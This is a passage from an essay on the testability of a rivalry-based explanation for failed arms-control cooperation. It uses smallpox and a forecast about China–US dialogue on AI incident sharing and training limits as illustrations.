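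Defenders can restore some of that testability by saying in advance where the tendency should be strong. The claim is easier to refute if it predicts failure when officials name the rival as the threat, the remedy would take away a weapon they value, and neither side can check on the other. That version would exclude smallpox beforehand instead of explaining it away afterwards. But it applies to fewer cases, and rivalry only partly explains the ones it gets right, because the loss of a valued weapon and the difficulty of inspection also contribute.

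Cases still in progress are useful because nobody can code them to fit a known result. Before the new dialogue between China and the United States goes much further, a defender of the argument could predict that the two governments will share reports of AI incidents but refuse verified limits on training while each thinks the other is close behind. The prediction would fail if they accepted such limits without first coming to trust each other. The other explanations would become more plausible if relations improved greatly and the two governments still refused.
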